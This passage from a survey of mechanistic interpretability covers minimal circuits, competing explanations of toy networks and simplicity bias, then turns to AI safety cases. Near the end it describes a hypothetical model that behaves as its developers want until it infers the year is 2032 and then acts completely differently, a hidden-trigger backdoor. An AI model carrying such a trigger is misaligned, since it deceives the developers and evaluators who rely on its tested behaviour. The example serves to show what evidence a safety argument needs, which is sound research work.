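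A two-part code could do the same for mappings, but the mapping it selects would depend on the number of tests. Suppose a linear mapping takes 960 bits, enough to specify a rotation in 16 dimensions at 8 bits per angle, and is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no tests, while a nonlinear mapping takes 20,000 bits and makes no errors. Correcting the linear mapping's errors takes about 0.47 bits per test, so it gives the shorter total for up to about 40,000 tests. With more tests, the code would select the nonlinear mapping, which performs the algorithm's computation itself.

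Comparing algorithms under the same limit on the mapping's complexity is more useful. If one algorithm needs only a linear mapping and another needs eight nonlinear layers, the network itself probably does more of the computation in the first case. Both algorithms would pass if the limit were looser and might fail if it were tighter.

### Minimal circuits and the smallest circuit

Researchers also limit the size of circuits, usually by looking for a "minimal" one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal", using a network with two binary inputs and six parts. Part *v*₁ copies *x*₂, *v*₂ and *v*₃ each copy *x*₁, *v*₄ and *v*₅ each compute *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and *v*₆ is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six parts, which always equals *x*₂ because the duplicates cancel.

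| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides giving the right output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | *v*₁ to *v*₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Smallest | No correct circuit has fewer parts | *v*₁ |

The locally minimal circuit is still larger than necessary, because *v*₂ and *v*₃ can be removed, but only together. There are five subset-minimal circuits: *v*₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine *v*₂ or *v*₃ with *v*₄ or *v*₅. *v*₁ copies *x*₂, while each pair obtains *x*₂ by computing *x*₁ twice so that *x*₁ cancels.

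The smallest circuit is the one with *v*₁, but it describes the whole network poorly because it implies that *v*₂ is irrelevant. If we set *v*₂ to zero in the full network, nothing cancels *v*₃, and the output becomes *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which is wrong whenever *x*₁ is 1. The real mechanism includes all the cancelling, which every minimal circuit leaves out.

The smallest circuit is also hard to find. A common method removes parts from the whole network one at a time, as long as the output stays right. Repeating this until every remaining part is necessary guarantees only a locally minimal circuit. He et al. point out that one example shows that a circuit of a given size works, but showing that it is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller circuit. In a network with 100 parts, someone who has found a working circuit of five would have to rule out about 4.1 million smaller ones, so "the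 smallest circuit" usually means the smallest one found so far.

Even when people can find the smallest explanation, it is sometimes not what they need. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its mirrored disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. Each of these is a minimal cause. A learning algorithm rewarded for finding small causes will report only the power supply, but whoever maintains the server needs to know every cause. Tsui and colleagues prove that no reward that scores each proposed cause separately can always recover the full list.

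### When several circuits are real

A network may have several ways to produce the same output, just as the server has several ways to fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, in which the evidence is too weak to tell explanations apart. Narrowing the set of allowed explanations, for instance by preferring simple ones, helps with underspecification. Overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions.

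Suppose two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either is 1. The circuits {A} and {B} both reproduce the behaviour and are equally short. Swapping the units leaves the network unchanged, so a simplicity measure that treats them alike cannot rank one circuit above the other. Disabling either unit alone does not change the output, but disabling both removes the behaviour. The correct explanation includes both units, so it is longer than either minimal circuit.

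The blog series "Which Circuit is it?" shows how far interventions can narrow down the explanations of a small XOR network. Circuits 34 and 44 tied when the test used only inputs and outputs, even with inputs far outside the normal range. In *poking and editing the circuits*, changing the activations of units inside the circuits slightly favoured circuit 34. Setting units outside the circuits to extreme values disrupted the behaviour that both circuits were supposed to explain. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then swapped whole circuits, and everything outside them, between runs on different inputs. Circuit 34 clearly scored best, mainly because the rest of the network contributed least to the behaviour when that circuit was left out. But several versions of circuit 34, with the same units and different connections, had the same score.

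Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran a similar check on language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons made a larger model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. To answer correctly, the model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 questions of this kind and, for each model, kept the ones it could answer. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model is asked only for the intermediate answer, such as Simba. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

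With 12 neurons there are only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its answer and 4 of the 13 where it was surer. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is only suggestive. The experiment shows which neurons can change an answer, but not how the model computes it.

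Another of his experiments shows how much the result can depend on the choice of intervention. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and zeroing them had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because their activations hardly vary between questions. The model depended on the neurons' usual activation level, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

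### Different circuits, same computation

Counting circuits may overstate the number of mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control group with a natural mixture. They ran an automatic circuit-finding method three times per group on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

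Connections differed between frequency bands, and rare tokens gave larger circuits, but the circuits were less specialised than these differences suggest. Connections found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In all the models except the smallest, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands showed that the internal representations were interchangeable. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits.

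To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Direct ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network, and the tests detected this difference. The tests could still have missed very small effects, or specialisation at particular text positions or in features within a component.

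The size of a circuit in this study therefore depended on the tokens used to find it, although the computation apparently stayed the same. Choosing the smallest of the 75 circuits would have revealed little about the mechanism. Keeping only the connections that appear in most runs also shortens the description, and it gives better evidence that the remaining connections matter.

When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component, including connections the search method didn't select. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore appear both short and accurate because the test uses connections that aren't counted in its length.

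Not all competing circuits are interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied how circuits change when researchers make different but defensible choices in the analysis, and found that its circuits differed in function. Researchers with two circuits have to test whether each can perform the other's function, because comparing their diagrams or sizes won't show this.

### Conditions for a unique answer

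There are also theorems about when an explanation is unique. Peng and colleagues' theorem about sparse dictionaries required directions distinct enough that the active features can be recovered from their sum. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for this. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of entries that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them adds up to zero. If

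spark > 2*m*,

then no activation vector has two different descriptions that each use at most *m* entries. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*m* entries that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out.

For example, a dictionary for points in a plane might have three entries, pointing east, north and north-east. Any two are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3. This makes descriptions with one entry unique, but not those with two, since a point two steps east and one step north is also one step east and about 1.4 steps north-east.

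Calculating the spark of a large dictionary takes too long, so researchers use stronger conditions that are easier to check. For example, if no two entries have a cosine similarity above 0.1, the spark is at least 11, which guarantees uniqueness for up to five active entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated about 200 active entries for real language models. Descriptions may well be unique far beyond the guaranteed range, but the guarantee doesn't cover the SAEs people use. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions. An SAE's encoder, which selects the active entries, may also be too simple to find the unique description when there is one.

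*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable under conditions that include being nearly at right angles to each other. This holds even when the number of features is unknown, and the identified set is the minimal one, so in this setting preferring fewer features provably leads to the right ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a result by Cui and colleagues that SAEs recover features that are extremely sparse and whose directions are never similar. Like most theorems in this area, both results assume that real, sparse features generated the activations, so they can't show that a language model has such features.

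Interventions can also make causal variables identifiable. Suppose a network's activations are a rotated copy of two independent variables, each with a standard normal distribution. We can't find the rotation by observation alone, because every rotation of the variables gives the same distribution. But if we change one variable and hold the other fixed, the activations move along the first variable's direction. Changing the second variable reveals the other direction. This is difficult in a language model, because researchers would have to know how to change one variable at a time before they had found the variables.

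Coarser descriptions seem to be more stable than fine ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that individual features vary between separately trained SAEs while the subspaces they span remain similar. It also cites work in which the algorithm stays much the same across training and model sizes, although different components carry it out. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to look for what stays the same and to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis.

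### Whether there has to be one answer

Some researchers expect a single right answer. Sharkey and colleagues write of "carving neural networks at their joints", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one true explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call this assumption the "One True Decomposition" and reject it. They point out that biologists can explain an animal's behaviour in terms of its organs, cells or molecules, and that none of these levels is the only real one. A neuron firing is a step in one mechanism and the result of a lower-level one, in which ion channels open and close. On this view, it may not be an error when larger SAEs split a feature into narrower ones. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

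This pluralism works well for descriptions at different levels, which can all be true together. It doesn't help with the toy network's paired and crossed comparisons. They are at the same level but imply different things about the first layer, and one of them is wrong. Many of the explanations Méloux and colleagues counted were incompatible in this way.

Pragmatists care about what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may be unnecessary for predicting or controlling a model, but that its absence is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that no explanation is correct for every purpose, but that there is an objective answer to which is best once researchers fix the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error. If several are equally good, the paper says researchers should report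 all of them. It accepts simplicity as a way to narrow the choice, provided researchers present it as an assumption and not as a finding. It also points out that people who believe in one true algorithm need identifiability more than anyone, because without it they can't know that they have found that algorithm.

For some purposes, researchers don't need to state the explanation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work in the same way without describing how either works. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the internal representations of one model's variants are as close to the other model's as to their own model's. They tested this on 600 networks built to detect permutations by six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting.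 The score was high for networks that used the same method, averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. If a small model and a large one match, researchers could study the small one instead. But making the variants requires knowing which parts don't affect the behaviour, and in their test on pretrained language models, Sun and Toneva identified those parts using circuits that other researchers had already found.

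## Whether trained networks use the simple mechanism

When several explanations fit a network about equally well, the network's origin might still give a reason to choose the shortest. Statistical theory doesn't show that short explanations are true in general, but a neural network is the product of training, and training may favour simple solutions. The argument goes like this:

1. Training tends to produce networks that compute simple functions.
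2. A network that computes a simple function uses a simple mechanism.
3. So the shortest explanation that matches a network is probably the true one.

A function is the relation between inputs and outputs, while a mechanism is the series of steps in between. ARC's circuit of random-looking gates always outputs TRUE, which is about the simplest function there is, but its mechanism takes 23 bits to explain. So a simple function doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism, and the argument depends on whether training gives simple functions simple mechanisms.

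### How far training favours simple functions

Researchers call the tendency of networks to fit their data with simple functions the simplicity bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether the two-part code can predict which function a network learns. In their theory, a network trained on N examples computes the function *p* that minimises

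L(*p*) + N × D(*p*).

L(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe *p*, and D(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per example that its errors add. The description length is fixed, but the total added by errors grows with the number of examples. Suppose one rule takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.3 bits per example, another takes 2,000 bits and adds 0.1, and a third takes 10,000 bits and adds none. The 100-bit rule gives the shortest total up to 9,500 examples, the 2,000-bit rule from there to 80,000, and the 10,000-bit rule after that.

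Marty's team trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The images contained up to three clues: the digit's shape, a colour that often correlated with the right answer, and a watermark. Colour was the easiest clue to learn. The watermark could be the most informative, but using it meant memorising a bank of random patterns. To estimate L(*p*) for a clue, the team trained networks on images where only that clue was informative and added up the excess loss during training.

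The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape as the data increased. In a separate comparison, they relied on shape until there was enough data to make memorising the watermarks worthwhile. Across many versions of the task, the dataset sizes at which the networks switched correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. The switches were more gradual than predicted, because a network can use two clues at once, while each of the theory's candidates uses only one.

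This is good evidence that training trades simplicity against fit much as MDL does. But under that tradeoff, the preferred function becomes more complex as the data grow, and language models train on enormous amounts of text. The experiment also measured only which clue a network used, not the steps it took to use it.

BIC measures a network's complexity with a penalty of (1/2) log *n* per parameter, which overstates the description length of a network with many redundant parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) replaces half the number of parameters in this penalty with the learning coefficient, λ. This coefficient describes how quickly the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε shrinks, which is roughly as ε^λ.

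For example, suppose a model has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and its loss is *u*² + *v*². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1, which is half the number of parameters. If the loss is just *u*², *v* can take any value, so these settings form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent the true distribution exactly, a two-part code exists whose length exceeds the ideal by about λ log *n*. This code gives short descriptions to functions that a large volume of parameter settings can produce. A function is simple in this sense if the architecture can express it easily, even if a person could not state it briefly.

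They then tested the theory on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5, then compared the precision each model needed with its local learning coefficient, an estimate of λ around the trained weights. Over much of training, the two rose together almost linearly (R² = 0.98). The estimates depend on technical settings and probably differ from the true values, and the fits leave out some stages of training. Still, the models generally became harder to compress during training, which is consistent with the shift towards complex functions in the digit experiment.

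The bias also depends on the architecture. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, build on evidence that the bias comes from the ReLU, the common unit that replaces negative values with zero. They used an algorithm to design new units for more than 20 datasets. The new units were hardly better than ReLUs for classifying images, but they did better for predicting numerical values, for data in tables and for algorithmic tasks. Teney and colleagues trace the improvement to more complex functions. The usual simplicity bias may therefore suit algorithmic tasks badly, and those are the tasks on which researchers have most often reverse-engineered whole networks.

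The premise about functions therefore holds in a limited form, because training favours functions that are simple for a given architecture and amount of data. A researcher's explanation is usually written in a different language, and it describes the steps of the computation as well as its outputs.

### Modular addition

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2, and can be written in one line of code. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on this task and found an equally neat mechanism, which later researchers called the "clock".

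In this account, the network places each number *a* on a circle at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). With 59 numbers, *w* is 2π*k*/59 for some whole number *k*, the circle's frequency. The network then adds the angles of the two inputs using identities such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,

and gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

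Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a slightly different network used another method. It also began with points on a circle, but it averaged their positions instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)),

so its direction reveals half the angle of the answer. The next layer doubles this angle. The final score is the clock's score multiplied by the absolute value of cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2), a factor that is small when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Zhong's team named this method the "pizza", because it divides the inside of the circle into slices.

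"The Clock and the Pizza" compares a network that learned its attention (how much it draws on each input) with one whose attention was fixed. Small changes to the representations of *a* and *b* should affect the scores differently in a network that uses the clock, and in the same way in one that uses the pizza. The pizza's scores should also depend on the distance between *a* and *b*, and a measure called distance irrelevance is close to 0 when they depend on it strongly.

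| Test | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry between the inputs | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Both networks were accurate, so checking their answers could not have distinguished them. Comparing their scores with only one formula could also have misled a researcher. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in its scores, which might look like reasonable support, but the pizza formula explained 99%.

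The clock is the shorter account when written in trigonometric functions, because its score has one fewer factor. But it requires multiplication, which a layer of ReLUs can only approximate. The pizza requires absolute values, which two ReLUs can compute exactly, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). A preference for simple mechanisms could therefore favour either account, depending on which operations count as simple.

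Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others used lines or complicated three-dimensional curves.

The pizza account also left a gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong's team had confirmed the doubling of the angle by listing a layer's outputs for all possible inputs, without explaining how the layer did it. The later explanation is that its units together approximate an integral. For any angle θ,

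∫ max(0, cos(θ − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = (2/3) cos 2θ,

where φ goes once around the circle. Each unit contributes roughly one value of φ, and a sum over many units comes close to the integral. "The layer doubles the angle" is a correct summary of what the layer does, but the mechanism takes longer to describe.

Two papers from 2025 try to unify the accounts. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A network can't do this exactly with 59, which is prime. Instead, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right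 answer is the number that belongs to every group.

McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. Their account covers more networks by leaving out details that may differ between them. That makes it a useful general description, but predicting the effect of changing a particular unit still requires those details.

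Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim, that the clock doesn't arise in practice. They model the input to each first-layer unit, before its ReLU, as

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′).

Neither equal nor independent values of φ and φ′ give the clock's circle. If φ and φ′ are equal in every unit, all the units with the same frequency depend on two quantities, cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*. These are the coordinates of the sum of the two points, which is the pizza's representation. If φ and φ′ are independent, the units depend on four quantities, and the inputs form the surface of a doughnut.

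The team examined the clock network that Zhong's team published and found that two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group of its units. The inputs formed the same filled disc as in the pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks, units in both kinds of transformer responded most when *a* and *b* were close together. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added or averaged, formed the doughnut instead.

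On this evidence, these networks don't use the clock, even though it was a short and elegant explanation supported by ablations. The two kinds of network may still differ in later steps, since Zhong's team found that their outputs depended on distance to very different degrees. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say they use the same algorithm because they share the same geometry, so the remaining dispute is partly about how much two networks can differ and still use the same mechanism.

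### Composing permutations

Researchers had a similar dispute about networks that combine permutations, or ways of reordering a list. Each network receives two of the 120 permutations of five items and must identify the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for permutations, modular addition and any other finite group, a set whose elements combine according to certain rules. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(*a*) to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

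trace(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹)).

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. When *c* is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Like the clock, this account is short and general, and Chughtai and colleagues supported it with ablations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that units sort permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that move item 1 to position 5". Two permutations applied in turn move item 1 to position 5 if the first moves it to some intermediate position and the second moves whatever is there to position 5. The network assigns a number to each intermediate position, positive for one permutation and negative for the other. If the positions match, the numbers cancel and the unit stays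 at zero. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of item and position, are enough to identify any permutation of five items.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 such networks. In 126 of them, removing the units that didn't follow the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution, which should prevent the cancellation, reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs had no effect. Except in the case of a matrix with one entry, the team found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices. They also explained that the trace formula had fitted the outputs because the number of cosets two permutations share is correlated with the trace.

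Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the two accounts are inconsistent with each other and use them to show why researchers need criteria for choosing between explanations. They also warn that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. For instance, counting the things an explanation refers to would favour a few matrices over dozens of cosets, but that count leaves out the computation needed to multiply those matrices.

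In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to judge the accounts. A better explanation should allow a proof to guarantee more accuracy with less computation. They also proposed their own account, based on a pattern both earlier teams had missed. Each matrix in a representation can rearrange a small set of points without moving any outside the set. For permutations of four items, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For permutations of five items, they can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the network has at least one unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these five points.

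This explains what the other teams saw. The units depend on matrix entries because the matrices move the points, and they are constant on cosets because many permutations move a given point to the same place. Wu and colleagues prove that a unit's response to one input has their structure if and only if it has both of these properties. The other teams had each described individual units correctly but had not worked out how the units combine. The better explanation includes both observations and more, so it is longer than either.

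They then trained 100 networks on permutations of five items:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported here |
| Sets of points, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Sets of points, the 55% of networks that fit the account | 91.7% | not reported separately |

A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against the coset account, because a proof has to assume the worst about everything an explanation leaves open. Wu's team say some of their assumptions may have been too strict. But when they repeated the earlier interventions on a network that couldn't be using the coset mechanism, the results still favoured the coset account, so passing those interventions was weak evidence for it.

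The networks that didn't fit are a problem for the idea that training finds the simple mechanism, because they had the same architecture and task as the others and also answered correctly. In some, a quantity that should have been constant varied between units. These networks had larger weights and higher loss, which suggests that training had stopped at an inferior solution. Others lacked some of the pairs of points.

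### Arithmetic in language models

One leading account of how language models do ordinary addition is that they use a collection of rough rules, and the other is that they use a single trigonometric algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the units that matter when a model completes a prompt such as "226 − 68 =". They found a sparse set of units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an input within a certain range, and raise the probability of the corresponding answers. They sorted these units into types, which together accounted for most of the model's accuracy. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because no single unit computes the answer and the rules don't follow any particular order.

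A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models of similar size and proposed a version of the clock (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025). They found that the models represent a number on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, a model combines their helices into the helix of the sum. Intervening on the helix changed the answers, so the models do use it.

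The same unit can fit both accounts. Suppose a unit's input is cos(2π(*s* − 7)/10), where *s* is the sum, and the unit becomes active when this is above 0.7. It then responds to sums that end in 6, 7 or 8. Another unit with a period of 100, centred on 50 and with a threshold of 0.8, responds to sums from 40 to 60 or from 140 to 160. Someone who lists the sums that activate these units will describe them as rules about last digits and ranges, while someone who looks at their inputs will see cosines.

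The helix is a much shorter description than the list of rules because one formula covers many units, and it predicts how a unit should respond to sums nobody has tested. But the list can include exceptions that the formula misses. The helix is the better explanation if those exceptions are small and random, but if they affect the model's answers, the list captures something real that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark also didn't establish exactly how the models turn two helices into one. Numbers on circles are compatible with both the pizza and the clock, so the dispute over modular addition is a reason to be careful about calling this mechanism a clock.

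### New inputs and backup components

A simplified model of a network can match it almost perfectly on familiar inputs and fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets. They simplified the networks' internal representations by keeping only a few dimensions or by grouping similar activations into clusters. They compared the simplified models with the originals on inputs that differed systematically from the training data, such as more deeply nested brackets.

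The simplified models were consistently less faithful on the new inputs. Sometimes the original network handled these inputs and the simplified model didn't. At other times the simplified model did better than the original, which is more worrying for safety assessments because a simple explanation could make a network look more reliable than it is.

Suppose a direction accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations on ordinary inputs. Leaving it out shortens the description and causes little error. But if the network uses that direction to track very deep nesting, the error becomes large on inputs with such nesting. Description length still favours omitting the direction as long as the data contain few of those inputs.

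Components that take over when others fail create a similar problem. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they removed these heads, the model's preference for "Mary" fell only slightly, because other heads that had contributed little before began to do the same job. Their circuit includes these "backup" heads. A circuit without them would be shorter, but it would wrongly predict that removing the main heads stops the behaviour.

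Modular addition has a small-scale version of this. In the pizza network, each of the three main circles had a companion circle suited to pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the main one. The main circles alone gave the right answer on 99.7% of inputs, the companions alone on 16.7%, and all six together on 100%. An explanation without the companions would be half as long and wrong on only about ten of the 3,481 possible inputs. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions mattered more early in training and became less important as training reduced unnecessary weights.

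More recent work tests directly for missing components, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with their adversarial ablations. These tests rule out short explanations that are correct only while the rest of the network works normally.

### Cases where the simple account held up

Some simple accounts have survived close study. Every permutation has a parity, even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. Parities combine in the same way as when adding even and odd numbers. Stander and colleagues found at least two units for parity in every network they trained, and Wu and colleagues later wrote out the exact formula with two units. Parity is the only case in which Stander's team accepted the proposal by Chughtai's team that the networks multiply representations.

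There is evidence that training favours mechanisms with fewer parts. Chughtai's team noticed that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the permutations of five items much more often than another. The number of dimensions can't explain the difference, since both have four. But the smallest set of points that the matrices rearrange has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete mechanism needs at least 25 units for the common one and 100 for the rare one. Wu and colleagues found that, across all the representations, the smaller this set is, the more often networks learn the representation. This supports a preference for simple mechanisms, but researchers could measure the relevant kind of simplicity only after they had understood the mechanism.

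The number of frequencies in modular addition gives more qualified support. An older theory predicted that a network would use every available frequency, which is 29 for addition with 59 numbers. Networks with one hidden layer do this when they receive each number as a separate input. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with more layers, or with learned representations of the numbers, use far fewer. The number grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus *n*, the size of the clock face. They prove that *m* randomly chosen frequencies are enough, with probability at least ρ, to put the right answer ahead of every other by at least a fraction δ of its score if

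*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, this requires 6 frequencies for a modulus of 59 and 11 for a modulus of 59,000.

But networks rarely learn the simplest solution, which uses one frequency. It gives the right answer by only a small margin, and additional frequencies increase that margin. Training does reduce the number of frequencies here, but the number stays well above the minimum. A researcher who assumed that a network uses the fewest frequencies that can do the task would usually be wrong, although assuming that it uses fewer than 29 would be right for most architectures.

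### Networks with planted mechanisms

These cases can't show how often the simple account is right, because researchers chose them for other reasons and still disagree about some of the answers. Networks with a known mechanism allow a fairer test. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. Its weights are unusually clean, so for *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues trained more realistic networks to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped activations between runs and penalised the network when its output didn't change as the intended circuit predicted. They also trained the parts outside the circuit to have no effect on the output.

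Benchmarks like these can show whether a method finds a small circuit when there is one. They are less informative about whether to expect one, because their designers start from short programs and prevent backup components. A method that always prefers fewer parts therefore has an advantage on these benchmarks that it might not have on an ordinary network.

Testing the preference for short explanations would require networks that compute the same function by mechanisms of different lengths, including some with redundant parts. Sun and Toneva's 600 permutation detectors come close, since they use six known methods for one task. Someone who saw only their outputs and chose the shortest explanation would give the same answer for all 600 networks, and it could be right for only one of the six methods. A useful experiment would measure how many interventions it takes before the shortest explanation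 consistent with the results is usually the mechanism planted in the network.

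## What a short explanation can support in a safety argument

Choosing the wrong explanation matters more when a company cites it as a reason to release a model than when a researcher is studying a toy network trained on modular addition.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks its conclusion into smaller claims so that a reviewer can see which evidence each claim depends on. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and AI companies have begun to write something similar. In an October 2025 pilot, Anthropic set out an argument about the risk of sabotage by its models. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it, along with evidence the report left out. Both endorsed Anthropic's assessment of the risk but questioned some of the arguments.

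Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its section on misalignment on eight numbered claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, using only the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who has only the report can check whether the claims support the conclusion, but cannot check the claims against the evidence.

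### Ordinary inputs, new inputs and hidden mechanisms

Someone might cite a mechanistic explanation to show that a system behaves well on ordinary inputs, that it will behave well on new ones, or that it contains no harmful mechanism. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example that distinguishes these claims. A model checks every input for signs of the current year. If it infers that the year is before 2032, it behaves exactly as its developers want. Otherwise, it does something completely different.

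| Claim | Evidence it needs | Is it true of the 2032 model? |
|---|---|---|
| It behaves well on ordinary inputs | Tests on a fresh random sample of those inputs | Yes, until 2032 |
| It behaves well on new kinds of input | An explanation whose steps match the network's, tested by intervention and on unfamiliar inputs | No |
| It contains no harmful mechanism | An account of the whole network, including whatever the explanation leaves over | No |

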